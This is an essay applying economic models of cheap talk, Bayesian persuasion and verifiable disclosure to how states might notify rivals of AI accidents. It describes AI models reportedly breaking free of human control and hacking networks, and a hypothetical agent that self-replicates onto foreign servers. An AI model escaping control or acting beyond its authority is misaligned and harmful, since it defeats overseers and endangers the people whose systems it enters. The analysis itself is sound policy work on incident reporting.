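# Precommitted disclosure rules versus discretionary warnings for AI incidents between states

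## Two ways to warn another state about an AI accident

Governments have agreements to tell each other about dangers that cross borders, such as disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, and missile launches that a neighbour could mistake for an attack. AI accidents have begun to look like another such danger. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said its AI models had broken free of human control and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Two months later Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI model had got into the country's healthcare systems. Ghoshal's *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (2026) calls this arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system. That same month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And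 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), though EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* still described it as a plan in November.

A state that has a channel to its rival can decide when to use it in two ways. It can give discretionary warnings, deciding case by case, after it learns what happened, whether to tell the rival. Or it can adopt a precommitted disclosure rule, which sets before any incident what events the state will report, to whom, how fast and with what content. The observable condition that requires a report under the rule is called the trigger, and the report itself is called a notification.

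A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. A company in country A uses an AI agent to test the company's own network for weaknesses. On Monday, its engineers find that the agent has copied itself to servers abroad and is still breaking into new ones. A's government knows by Tuesday. Country B is A's main rival in AI, and its hospitals and power companies run the same software as the machines the agent has already entered, so they may be next. B could protect them by disconnecting their networks for a few days, at great expense.

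If A warns B, B has to consider whether the warning is false. Even if no agent was loose, A would gain if B's laboratories stopped work for a week to search their systems. If A says nothing, B cannot tell whether there was no accident or A is hiding one to avoid embarrassment, compensation claims from foreign victims, or revealing what its models can do. Both doubts are plausible between the two leading AI powers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks about AI notifications held amid fierce competition and accusations of AI theft. Theft makes the problem worse. If someone stole the weights of A's best model (the learned numbers that make it work), A might suspect B, and if B was the thief, a warning would reveal how much A knows.

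### The parts of a rule

A rule for the runaway agent needs at least six parts. The right-hand column gives one invented version.

| Part | What the states must settle | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which observable event starts the clock | An AI agent is running on outside computers and its developer has failed to stop it for one hour |
| Deadline | How long the sender has | Six hours from the trigger |
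| Recipient | Who gets the notification | The duty officer at B's cybersecurity agency |
| Content | The least that the message must contain | Time of discovery, types of system affected, the agent's known methods, a contact |
| Who carries it out | Who sends it, and on whose authority | A's own agency, under standing orders, with no minister's approval |
| Exceptions | What the sender may leave out | The model's weights and source code, but never the event itself |

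The trigger is hard to write because people do not agree on what an AI incident is. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses that could have. Their scale also includes two earlier stages, hazards (flaws in a system) and situations that expose those flaws to the outside world. If the trigger were actual harm, B would be notified only after the hospitals had gone down. A trigger set at hazards would oblige A to report every flaw in every model, and B would soon stop reading the reports. Wei and Heim also leave out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so a rule between states would have to name the theft of model weights separately.

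Wei and Heim built their framework from reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Firms and workers in these industries mostly report to agencies of their own country, but one of the framework's observations also applies to rival states. A reporting system can be designed for learning or for accountability, and few achieve both, because people who expect a fine stop reporting. A state that expects sanctions after a notification has the same reason to stay silent, so the two sides may also need to agree on what the receiver can do with the information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The review matters for credibility because it gives B a chance to find out whether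 A followed the rule.

The last two rows of the table determine how much a rule constrains A in practice. If the exceptions include "unless national security requires otherwise", A's ministers will again have discretion on Tuesday morning over whether to warn B, because nearly any serious AI accident involves national security. The proposal that Lim and Kok describe covers AI incidents that threaten national security, which are also the ones a government would most like to keep secret.

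### What the receiver makes of a message

In economic models of communication, the sender knows something and the receiver must decide how to react. Here A is the sender and B is the receiver. B's prior is the probability it assigns to the hazard before any message arrives, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. The action threshold is the posterior at which protective action becomes worthwhile.

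In a hypothetical example, disconnecting the networks costs B 5 billion dollars, an attack on connected networks would cost 10 billion, and disconnecting prevents the whole loss. Disconnecting is worthwhile when the probability of an attack times 10 exceeds 5, so the action threshold is 50 percent. If B's prior probability of an attack is 30 percent, B stays connected unless it receives a message.

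Now A sends a warning. B believes that A always warns when the hazard is real and also warns in one out of ten cases when it is not. Real warnings then arrive with probability 0.30 and false ones with probability 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the posterior is 0.30 / 0.37, or about 81 percent, and B disconnects. If B believes instead that A would send the same warning whether or not the hazard is real, the posterior stays at the prior of 30 percent, and B ignores the warning. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) makes the general point that a rational receiver has no reason to pay attention to a sender who always wants the same action and can say anything, because that sender will say whatever brings the action about.

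The same arithmetic applies to silence. If A never invents an accident but reports only half of the real ones, then after a month without a report B should put the chance of an accident at 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 percent. That is down from 30 percent but still too high to reassure B much. B's estimate falls to zero only if B is sure that A reports every accident.

### Talk, evidence and commitment

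Cheap talk is a message that the sender can choose freely and loses nothing by sending, and that the receiver cannot check. It can still be informative. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and only the applicant, Sally, knows her ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally overwhelmed in the demanding one, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, the employer learns nothing from her claim. According to the paper, listeners start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

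When state A warns state B about an AI agent, B will ask whether A has a reason to mislead it. If the agent is also attacking A's own networks, and A needs B's help to shut down servers on B's territory, the two share an interest and a telephone call may be enough. If A benefits from B's alarm whatever the facts are, the call is useless. Most real cases probably lie in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) shows that in such cases the sender will report only a broad range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges become broader as the two parties' interests diverge.

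A sender can withhold verifiable information but cannot falsify it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. If the agent has entered 40 servers, A may say "between 10 and 1,000", or say nothing useful, but it may not say "none". A copy of the agent's code or the logs of its break-ins might come close to this standard, if B's engineers can test them. Such evidence addresses B's fear of a false warning, but it does much less about the risk of A staying silent, at least where B cannot tell whether A has anything to report.

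Commitment means that the sender cannot depart from its announced rule once it knows the facts. *Information Bargaining* (2025) defines commitment as choosing the rule before events begin, honestly telling the receiver what the rule is, and then following it. Between states, each part can fail separately. For example, A could publicly sign a notification agreement but secretly give its officials instructions about exceptions. A would then have chosen a rule in advance but misled B about its content.

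The standard model with full commitment is Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender fixes in advance how its messages will depend on events and the receiver updates its beliefs accordingly. Frechette (2017) sorts models by whether messages are verifiable and whether the sender can commit. Cheap talk has neither property, disclosure games have only verifiable messages, and Bayesian persuasion has only commitment. Commitment can also be partial. Its degree, ρ, is the probability that the announced rule determines the message, rather than the sender choosing it afterwards. B can rely on the rule completely when ρ = 1, while at ρ = 0 the rule has no effect on messages and every message is a discretionary warning.

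### Why a sincere promise may not last

A government that honestly intends to report accidents can still have a commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper on economic policy. Their simplest example is a flood plain where society is better off if nobody builds houses. Once houses are there, though, protecting them with dams and levees is better than letting them flood. A government may sincerely announce that it will never build the dams, but people can see that it will want to once they have moved in. So they build houses, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to promise is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

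The mathematics is short. Let S be the thing the government wants to maximise, π₂ its policy in period 2, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in periods 1 and 2. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that waits until period 2 sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0,

because x₁ has already happened. A government planning in period 1 would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

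An expected policy can affect what people do beforehand. Unless that effect is zero, the plan made in advance will differ from the decision made on the day.

For A and B, x₁ is how far B trusts A's silence before any accident, and π₂ is what A does once one happens. Suppose B's trust is worth 5 a year to A, because B keeps trade open and does not put its networks on a war footing. An accident happens one year in ten, and A loses 20 by reporting it. If B believes A's promise to report, the promise is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 a year to A. Once an accident happens, however, A has already benefited from that year's trust. It would lose 20 by reporting and nothing by hiding the accident if B never finds out, so it hides the accident. B can predict this, so it withholds its trust from the start. A ends up with 0 instead of the 3 a year it could have had by committing itself to reporting, if it had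 a way to do so.

This sum leaves out the effect on later years. If B were certain to discover the concealment and would never trust A again, A would lose 3 in every later year, and after seven years the loss would exceed the 20 it had saved. That could lead a patient government to disclose the accident, but a minister who expects to leave office in two years may not consider losses that far ahead.

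The Nobel committee's background paper, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when a government wants only what is best for its own citizens. Rival states also have conflicting interests, which presumably strengthens the case for binding rules and makes them harder to achieve. Domestic remedies include laws against building on the flood plain and the central bank reforms of the 1990s, which the committee traces back to this research. But if A and B agree on a disclosure rule, no parliament or court above them could compel A to report.

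### Three questions about a binding rule

A binding rule might make warnings more believable, so that the same message would more often lift B's posterior past its action threshold. Theorists can work out whether it would for a receiver who reasons perfectly. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people reason that way, because the experimenter can set ρ and observe how receivers respond.

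A rule would not necessarily make warnings more truthful, since a sender can bind itself to a misleading one. In the leading example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor commits to an investigation that sometimes points to the guilt of an innocent defendant. The judge knows this but still convicts when the investigation points to guilt. Experiments can also help test whether a rule makes warnings more truthful, because the experimenter knows the facts behind each message. Researchers can also compare what states reported under treaties on disease and nuclear accidents with what later came to light, although the comparison leaves out accidents that stayed hidden. For AI, they can check whether a draft trigger would have caught incidents that are already public.

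Neither theory nor laboratory experiments can settle whether a state can bind itself, because theorists assume commitment and experimenters impose it. Kamenica and Gentzkow list real settings where the assumption is reasonable, but the clearest ones have an authority in the background. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused because the Supreme Court has ruled so, and medical journals reject trials that researchers did not register beforehand. Little finds commitment most plausible when the sender is setting up a durable institution, and doubtful in most conversations between individuals. A notification agreement might be such an institution. Evidence on whether states can bind themselves has to come from how they have behaved under the agreements they signed, and from what the United States and China have been willing to put in writing. That evidence is open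 to selection bias, because the states that sign a notification treaty may be the ones that expected to have little to hide.

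## What a binding rule changes in theory

Economists work out what a disclosure rule would change by comparing what the receiver believes under discretion with what it believes under full commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full commitment gives a sender at least as high a payoff as any other way of communicating with the same receiver.

Economists built these models for courts, sales, lobbying and bank runs, so applying them to AI accidents between states is an inference. It assumes that A and B start with the same prior and that B knows what A wants, which may not be true of rivals. Little finds commitment models poorly suited even to explaining most of what researchers observe in campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

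### What a discretionary warning can convey

Suppose A has had an accident whose severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. B wants to match its response to the severity, for example by disconnecting 30 percent of its networks when the severity is 0.3. A wants B's response to exceed the severity by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between B's response and the response that side prefers.

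A cannot simply report the number. If B believed every figure, A would report 0.4 when the truth was 0.3 and the bias 0.1, and so get exactly the response it prefers. B knows this and would discount the figure. That leaves A with the broad ranges, or intervals, that Sobel and Crawford describe. The boundaries have to sit where the sender is indifferent between two neighbouring messages, since otherwise it would shade its report one way or the other. For severities that are all equally likely, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, turns this condition into a rule for successive boundaries:

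θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, A can use at most two distinct messages, "mild" for severities below 0.3 and "severe" for those above. B responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, A would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. The maximum is five messages with a bias of 0.02 and three with a bias of 0.05. With a bias of 0.25 or more, A can convey nothing about severity.

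This vagueness hurts A as well as B. In Wolitzky's version, B's expected loss is the variance that remains after the message, and A's expected loss is that variance plus b². With a bias b of 0.1 and two messages, the remaining variance is about 0.031, so A loses about 0.041 on average. If A could bind itself to report the exact severity, the variance would vanish and A would lose only 0.01. A would choose an honest rule here without outside pressure, because exaggeration gains it nothing on average once B allows for it.

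That result depends on B being able to scale its response, but many protective measures, such as disconnecting a hospital network, are closer to all or nothing. It also depends on A wanting B to respond less to a smaller accident. A rival that benefits whenever B's laboratories stop work does not have that preference.

### A sender that always wants a reaction

In the all-or-nothing case, the prior probability that a shared hazard is real is 0.2. B either disconnects its networks or leaves them running, and it loses 0.5 if it disconnects for nothing or stays connected during a real attack. Because the two losses are equal, B's threshold for disconnecting is a posterior of 0.5. With no information, B stays connected and is wrong one time in five, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A wants B to disconnect whether or not the hazard is real.

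Under discretion, A would send a warning whether or not the hazard was real, so B's posterior would stay at 0.2. B therefore ignores every warning, even true ones, which is bad for both states when the hazard is real.

Now suppose A binds itself to warn B whenever there is a hazard, and also in a fraction f of the cases where there is none. After a warning, B's posterior probability of a hazard is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f).

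| Share of harmless cases that bring a warning (f) | B's posterior after a warning | How often B disconnects | B's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (truthful rule) | 1.00 | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 28% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.45 | never | 0.10 |

A's best rule is the one with 25 percent. Every extra false alarm up to that point makes B disconnect more often, and one step beyond it B stops listening. B disconnects in 40 percent of cases although it knows that only 20 percent are real. Nobody has deceived it: B has read the rule, has done the arithmetic, and finds disconnecting no worse than staying connected. (The models let the receiver break a tie in the sender's favour. A could set the rate at 24 percent, which puts the posterior at 0.51, and B would then strictly prefer to act.)

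B's expected loss is 0.1, the same as when B ignored every message. The rule has replaced missed attacks with needless shutdowns that cause an equal expected loss, and only A gains. Under a truthful rule, B disconnects only when it should, and its loss falls to zero. Both rules are fully binding and B fully believes both, so a credible rule does not necessarily benefit the receiver.

### Who writes the rule

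The wording of the trigger would set the false-alarm rate, since no government would write "25 percent false alarms" into an agreement. A trigger such as "unexplained network traffic from an AI agent" would go off in many harmless cases, while one that required a confirmed break-in would go off in few. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly describe their prosecutor as choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. A could reach its preferred rate through technical language that looks neutral.

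Compared with having no rule, A gains at every false-alarm rate from 0 to 25 percent, and B gains at every rate below 25. Negotiators would be dividing that gain. B could try to push the rate down, for example by announcing beforehand that it will ignore all warnings issued under a rule that allows false alarms. If A believed this, it would choose the truthful rule, because a reaction in 20 percent of cases is better for it than none. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when both parties can commit and the receiver has some action that the sender likes least. But B would have trouble committing to this threat. Under a 10 percent rule, B would lose about 0.36 on average by ignoring a warning and about 0.14 by heeding it, so A can expect B to heed it.

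B is also better off if A cannot tell exactly how cautious it is. Suppose B's threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Under the 25 percent rule, a warning raises the posterior only to 0.5, so B acts on half of the warnings, or in 20 percent of all cases. If A cuts its false alarm rate to 6.25 percent, a warning raises the posterior to 0.8 and B always acts on it, in 25 percent of all cases. A therefore prefers the more honest rule. B's own intelligence sources could have a similar effect, because if a warning raises the posterior only just to the threshold, any contrary evidence would bring it back below.

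When warnings are discretionary, closer interests make messages more precise, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender reports only an interval containing the truth. When the sender commits to a rule, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer interests can make its best rule less informative. For example, if B became readier to protect itself and its threshold for disconnecting fell from 0.5 to 0.4, A could raise its false alarm rate from 25 to 37.5 percent and B would still disconnect after every warning.

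### A sender that wants no reaction

By contrast, a state whose own laboratory has had an accident will often want B to carry on as before, keeping trade open and asking no questions. This state is the concealing sender, and B's costs and threshold are unchanged.

At a prior of 0.2, B is already doing what the concealing sender wants, so no rule can improve the sender's outcome. A rule requiring truthful disclosure would make B react in the 20 percent of cases in which an incident has occurred. By this reasoning, a state that its rival trusts has nothing to gain from signing.

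At a prior of 0.6, perhaps after a run of rumours, B disconnects by default. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, all from needless shutdowns. Denials do not help A, because it would deny an accident whether or not one had happened. But A can gain from a binding rule. Suppose A commits to saying "all clear" whenever there has been no accident, and also after two thirds of accidents. It then says "all clear" in 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 80 percent of cases. Half of those involve an accident, so B's posterior is exactly 0.5 and it stays connected. In the other 20 percent, A admits the accident and B disconnects. B's expected loss is still 0.2. Under a truthful rule, A would say "all clear" in 40 percent of cases and B would lose nothing.

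In a notification agreement, A will usually signal "all clear" by staying silent. Without a rule, silence leaves B's estimate of the probability of danger at 0.6, because A would keep quiet whatever had happened. Silence lowers the estimate to 0.5 under the concealing sender's best rule and to 0 under a truthful rule. B can interpret silence only if it knows which events would have led A to give notice, and it can know that only if A has fixed them in advance. In the draft agreement between A and B, the exceptions clause determines how much A can hide by staying silent, much as the looseness of the trigger determines the rate of false alarms.

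The trusted state may still come to want a rule, because B's beliefs will change with the news. Suppose B's prior probability of an accident is 0.2, with a one-in-three chance that a rumour will raise it to 0.6. Otherwise, events will clear A and the probability will fall to zero. With no rule, B disconnects whenever the rumour appears, 33 percent of the time. If A has adopted a truthful rule beforehand, B disconnects only when there has been an accident, 20 percent of the time. Even a state that would rather conceal everything therefore does better with a truthful rule than with none, provided that it expects to come under suspicion. It would do better still with its own two-thirds rule, under which B would disconnect about 7 percent of the time.

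### Finding the best rule from a graph

Both best rules come from a method called concavification, which starts from a graph of the sender's payoff against B's belief. For the sender that wants a reaction, the payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. A rule splits the prior into several possible posteriors, whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other restriction, so a sender that can commit can choose any split with the right average.

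If a rule splits B's belief between two points on the graph, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. The best rule uses the line that is highest at the prior. For a prior of 0.2, that line runs from belief 0, where the payoff is 0, to belief 0.5, where it is 1. Its height at the prior is 0.4, which is the 40 percent in the first example. The ends of the line are the posteriors the rule should produce. B should be certain that there is no hazard in 60 percent of cases, and should see an even chance of one in the other 40 percent.

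The table shows how often each sender gets what it wants from B.

| Prior | Wants a reaction: no rule | Truthful rule | Its own best rule | Wants no reaction: no rule | Truthful rule | Its own best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

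A sender prefers a truthful rule to no rule only in the rows where B would, by default, act against the sender's interests. In the other rows, B already does what the sender wants, so truthful information can only hurt the sender.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that senders whose preferences do not depend on the facts can join only points of equal height on the same graph when they use cheap talk, meaning messages sent without commitment. If one message gave the sender a better result than another, the sender would always send it. The value of commitment is the difference in height, at the prior, between the best line of any slope and the best level line. In the example with a prior of 0.2, the sender that wants a reaction gets 0.4 with commitment and nothing without it.

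A sender can sometimes benefit without commitment, though. In Lipnowski and Ravid's leading example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and the status quo at 0, and the lawmaker must be at least three-quarters sure that a reform is good before adopting it. Without commitment, the think tank can earn an expected payoff of 1. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also in a third of the cases when it is not. This makes the lawmaker exactly three-quarters sure, and the lawmaker follows the recommendation only half the time, so the think tank gains nothing by making it more often. With commitment, the same recommendations would earn the think tank 5/3, by Wolitzky's calculation, because the lawmaker would always follow them.

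The equivalent for A and B is a telephone call about which of B's systems is in danger, when B already accepts that one of them is. Such a call can be informative even from a rival that would be pleased to see either one shut down. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because they require the sender to vary its messages with facts it does not care about. If A even slightly preferred to see B's power grid shut down rather than its hospitals, that preference would probably determine the message.

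### Evidence in place of a promise

So far, B has had to rely on trust or a rule when judging A's messages. If B can verify the information, arguably no rule is needed. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may conceal any fact about a product but may not misstate one. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

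Economists call this reasoning unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades, and it works the same way for an accident. Suppose B knows that A's runaway agent has entered somewhere between 0 and 100 machines, with every number equally likely. A can prove the true figure and wants as mild a reaction as possible. If A disclosed only figures below 20, B would take silence to mean 60 on average. A would then rather reveal a figure of 45 than let B assume 60. Once A discloses all figures below 60, B takes silence to mean 80 on average, and once A discloses all figures below 80, 90. The process stops only when A discloses every figure.

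Milgrom points out that this takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer cannot check that statement, the argument fails. Dye's (1985) *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* asks why company managers withhold information that would not harm their firms' earnings if released. One answer, as Smith presents the model, is that investors do not know whether the manager has learned anything. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so investors may mistake a manager who is hiding bad news for one who has none.

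This fits accidents even better than it fits earnings. Dye's uninformed manager has, on average, average news. A state that has had no accident has the best news there is, so hiding among such states is more attractive. Let q be B's prior that A has had an accident at all, and let the number of machines be as before. A reveals an accident only if the true figure is lower than the average that B infers from silence. If x is that cutoff as a fraction of 100, consistency requires

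x = (1 − √(1 − q²)) / q

| B's prior that there was an accident (q) | A reveals accidents smaller than | Share of accidents that A hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100 machines | none |
| 0.9 | 63 machines | 37% |
| 0.5 | 27 machines | 73% |
| 0.2 | 10 machines | 90% |

When B is certain that something happened, A discloses everything. When B's prior is 0.2, A admits the trivial accidents and hides nine out of ten. Perfect evidence is therefore a good substitute for a rule when the accident is already public but a poor one when it is secret, which is when B most needs a warning. Concealment can also be detected afterwards. Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observes that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then produce information showing that matters are less bad than feared, the managers reveal that they had the information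 all along. A government that publishes reassuring logs the day after a foreign newspaper breaks the story reveals its concealment in the same way.

Disclosure may also harm A directly, which stops the unravelling even when B knows that A has something to tell. If revealing the details exposes what A's models can do, and A counts that as equivalent to 10 extra machines, it will hide every accident above 80. Smith adds that a firm facing disclosure costs would prefer to commit never to disclose, because disclosure does not change its share price on average and so brings no gain to offset the cost.

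A state can also combine evidence with a smaller promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender that commits only to an investigation, sees the result in private, and may then withhold the result but not fake it. The possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment, because the receiver knows that a result exists and becomes suspicious if it is withheld. For A and B this suggests a report at fixed intervals, such as a weekly file from an agreed monitoring system that A must send even when the system has found nothing, so that B no longer has to guess whether there was anything to report. B would need to be sure that the monitoring runs as agreed and that A cannot forge the file. Engineers may find this easier to arrange than a promise to confess, though still not easy.

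### One alert for many receivers

A warning about an AI accident may reach many governments and companies at once, and each will then worry about what the others will do. If every customer of a shared computing network leaves because they fear the others are leaving, the network can fail even though nothing serious was wrong with it. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) studies how an authority that wants only to prevent such a failure should release what it knows.

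Their simplest case has two players, which here are two countries that use the same network. The network may be bad (it fails whatever they do), medium (it holds only if both stay) or good (it holds regardless). A country that leaves at once gets 1. One that stays to the end gets 2 if the network holds and 0 if it fails. One that waits and leaves later also gets 1, minus a small delay penalty c if the network fails. In this example, the chances of a bad, medium and good network are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

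An immediate announcement that the network is not bad does not stop a panic. If each country expects the other to leave, staying is worthwhile only when the network is good, which now has a probability of one in nine. Staying is then worth 2/9 and leaving is worth 1, so both leave.

In Basak and Zhou's solution, the authority promises a single announcement a short time ahead, when it will raise an alert if, and only if, failure has become inevitable given any departures so far. For a country that waits and follows the announcement, the worst case is that the other leaves immediately. Even then, with a delay cost of 0.05, waiting is worth 2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.055, compared with 1 for leaving at once. So each country waits, whatever it expects the other to do. If no alert comes, both stay, since a country that meant to leave anyway would not have waited. The network therefore fails only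 when it is truly bad. This works if the delay cost c is less than the probability of "good" divided by one minus that probability, here about 0.11.

The alert must take departures into account. Otherwise, a country could wait, hear nothing and still be caught in the failure of a network that others had already left. Extra disclosure can also remove the guarantee, which relies on each country thinking that either choice might be a mistake. The guarantee disappears if the authority announces at the start that the network is not bad and also promises the later alert.

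Basak and Zhou assume an authority that keeps its promise and has no other aims. A government whose own laboratory caused the trouble might well be tempted to hold back the alert. Their result also requires that people lose little by waiting, and they acknowledge that it fails if collapse can immediately follow the first departures. For a runaway agent that enters new machines every few minutes, a six-hour deadline could be far too long, and customers would have good reason to leave without waiting for an alert.

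## What happens when the rule may not be followed

Suppose A has signed a truthful rule to warn B whenever there is a real hazard and at no other time. A duty officer has standing orders to follow it, but a minister may telephone the officer and dictate a different message. The degree of commitment, ρ, is the chance that the minister does not call. B can read the rule, but it cannot tell whether a particular message came from the rule or from the minister.

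*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) models a sender that might not follow its own rule. The sender publicly chooses a rule, then learns the facts and privately chooses the message it would now prefer to send. With probability ρ, the receiver gets the message that follows the rule; otherwise, it gets the one the sender chose privately.

### How often the rule must hold

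In the earlier example, the sender always wants a reaction, the prior is 0.2 and the action threshold is 0.5. Whenever the minister steps in, B gets a warning, whatever the facts. Under the truthful rule, B gets a warning in every real case, and in harmless cases only when the minister steps in. B's posterior after a warning is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.6 this comes to 0.2 / 0.52, or 0.385. B ignores the warning, although six messages in ten come from a perfectly honest rule. At ρ = 0.9 the posterior is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71, and B disconnects. Writing μ for the prior and q for the action threshold, and setting the posterior equal to q, gives the lowest degree of commitment at which warnings work:

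ρ = (q − μ) / (q(1 − μ))

In the example, this threshold is ρ = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. No other rule does better below it, because any false alarm written into the rule would lower the posterior further. The threshold also follows from the earlier result that B tolerates false alarms in at most 25 percent of harmless cases, since the minister's interference alone reaches that limit at ρ = 0.75.

| ρ | B's posterior after a warning, truthful rule | B's response | B's expected loss | False-alarm rate A would choose for the rule |
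| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | ignores it | 0.10 | no rule works |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | disconnects | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | disconnects | 0.08 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | disconnects | 0.04 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.00 | disconnects | 0 | 25% |

The last column applies if A writes the rule alone. A would add to the minister's false alarms until the total reached 25 percent, so a less reliable sender would publish a stricter rule. B would gain nothing from this because its loss would stay at 0.10 throughout.

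The rule must be much more reliable when the hazard is rare. With the same action threshold, ρ must be at least 0.95 if the prior is 0.05, and at least 0.99 if the prior is 0.01. ρ can be lower if missing an attack is much worse for B than disconnecting unnecessarily. If it is nine times as bad, the action threshold falls to 0.1, and a ρ of 0.53 is enough at a prior of 0.05.

The formula also covers the concealing sender if μ is B's prior probability that nothing has happened. If B puts the chance of an accident at 60 percent, A's silence can reassure it when ρ is at least one third. The required ρ rises to 0.75 if B puts the chance at 80 percent, and to about 0.95 if B puts it at 95 percent. The more a rival suspects an accident, the more reliable a government's rule must be for its silence to reassure.

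Using a single ρ for all events favors the sender, because ministers presumably interfere most when the stakes are highest. For a concealing sender, only compliance after a real accident matters. A government that sends 99 routine notifications and suppresses the one serious case complies 99 percent of the time, but its ρ for serious cases is zero.

### When the message carries proof

If A can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, Fréchette and colleagues find that commitment has the opposite effect. Below a second threshold, A discloses everything. Above it, A discloses less. The threshold is

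ρ = q(1 − μ) / (q(1 − μ) + (1 − q)μ)

which is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 in the running example.

At one extreme, there is no commitment and the unravelling argument applies. A shows its proof whenever the hazard is real, so B takes the absence of proof to mean that there is no hazard. B disconnects only in the 20 percent of cases where the hazard is real, and loses nothing.

With full commitment, A can get B to disconnect 40 percent of the time, the same as with unverifiable messages. A promises to prove harmlessness in three quarters of the harmless cases, and to stay silent in the other quarter and whenever the hazard is real. When A is silent, there is an even chance that the hazard is real, so B disconnects.

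A minister who can intervene undermines this scheme. The minister will withhold proof of harmlessness in harmless cases, because silence makes B disconnect, and is assumed to show the proof in real ones. Silence therefore covers more harmless cases and fewer real ones. At ρ = 0.8, even under a rule that always proves harmlessness, silence is equally likely to cover a real case or a harmless one (probability 0.16 each), which is just enough to make B disconnect. Below 0.8, B stays connected when it hears nothing, so A can make it disconnect only by showing evidence of a real incident. B's expected loss is zero below 0.8, jumps to 0.08 at 0.8 and rises to 0.10 at full commitment.

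So a receiver that can test the evidence may do better without a binding rule, at least if the sender would have drafted the rule. But this result assumes that A always knows the facts and can prove them either way. In practice A could hardly prove that no agent had escaped, so it could hide an escape by staying silent, as in Dye's model. Fréchette and colleagues also warn that the clean contrast between the two kinds of message depends on having only two states of the world and two actions.

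### Why a weaker institution can report more

If B has only two possible responses, a lower ρ never helps B when A writes the rule and the messages are unverifiable. A lower ρ can help B if B also has a response in between, such as filtering traffic from A's networks without cutting them off.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least three quarters sure that the economy is good, none (0) if it is at least three quarters sure that the economy is bad, and a small one (1) in between. The leader commissions a report from the central bank and announces how the bank will prepare it. With probability ρ, the bank is independent and follows the announced method. Otherwise, the leader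 dictates the result.

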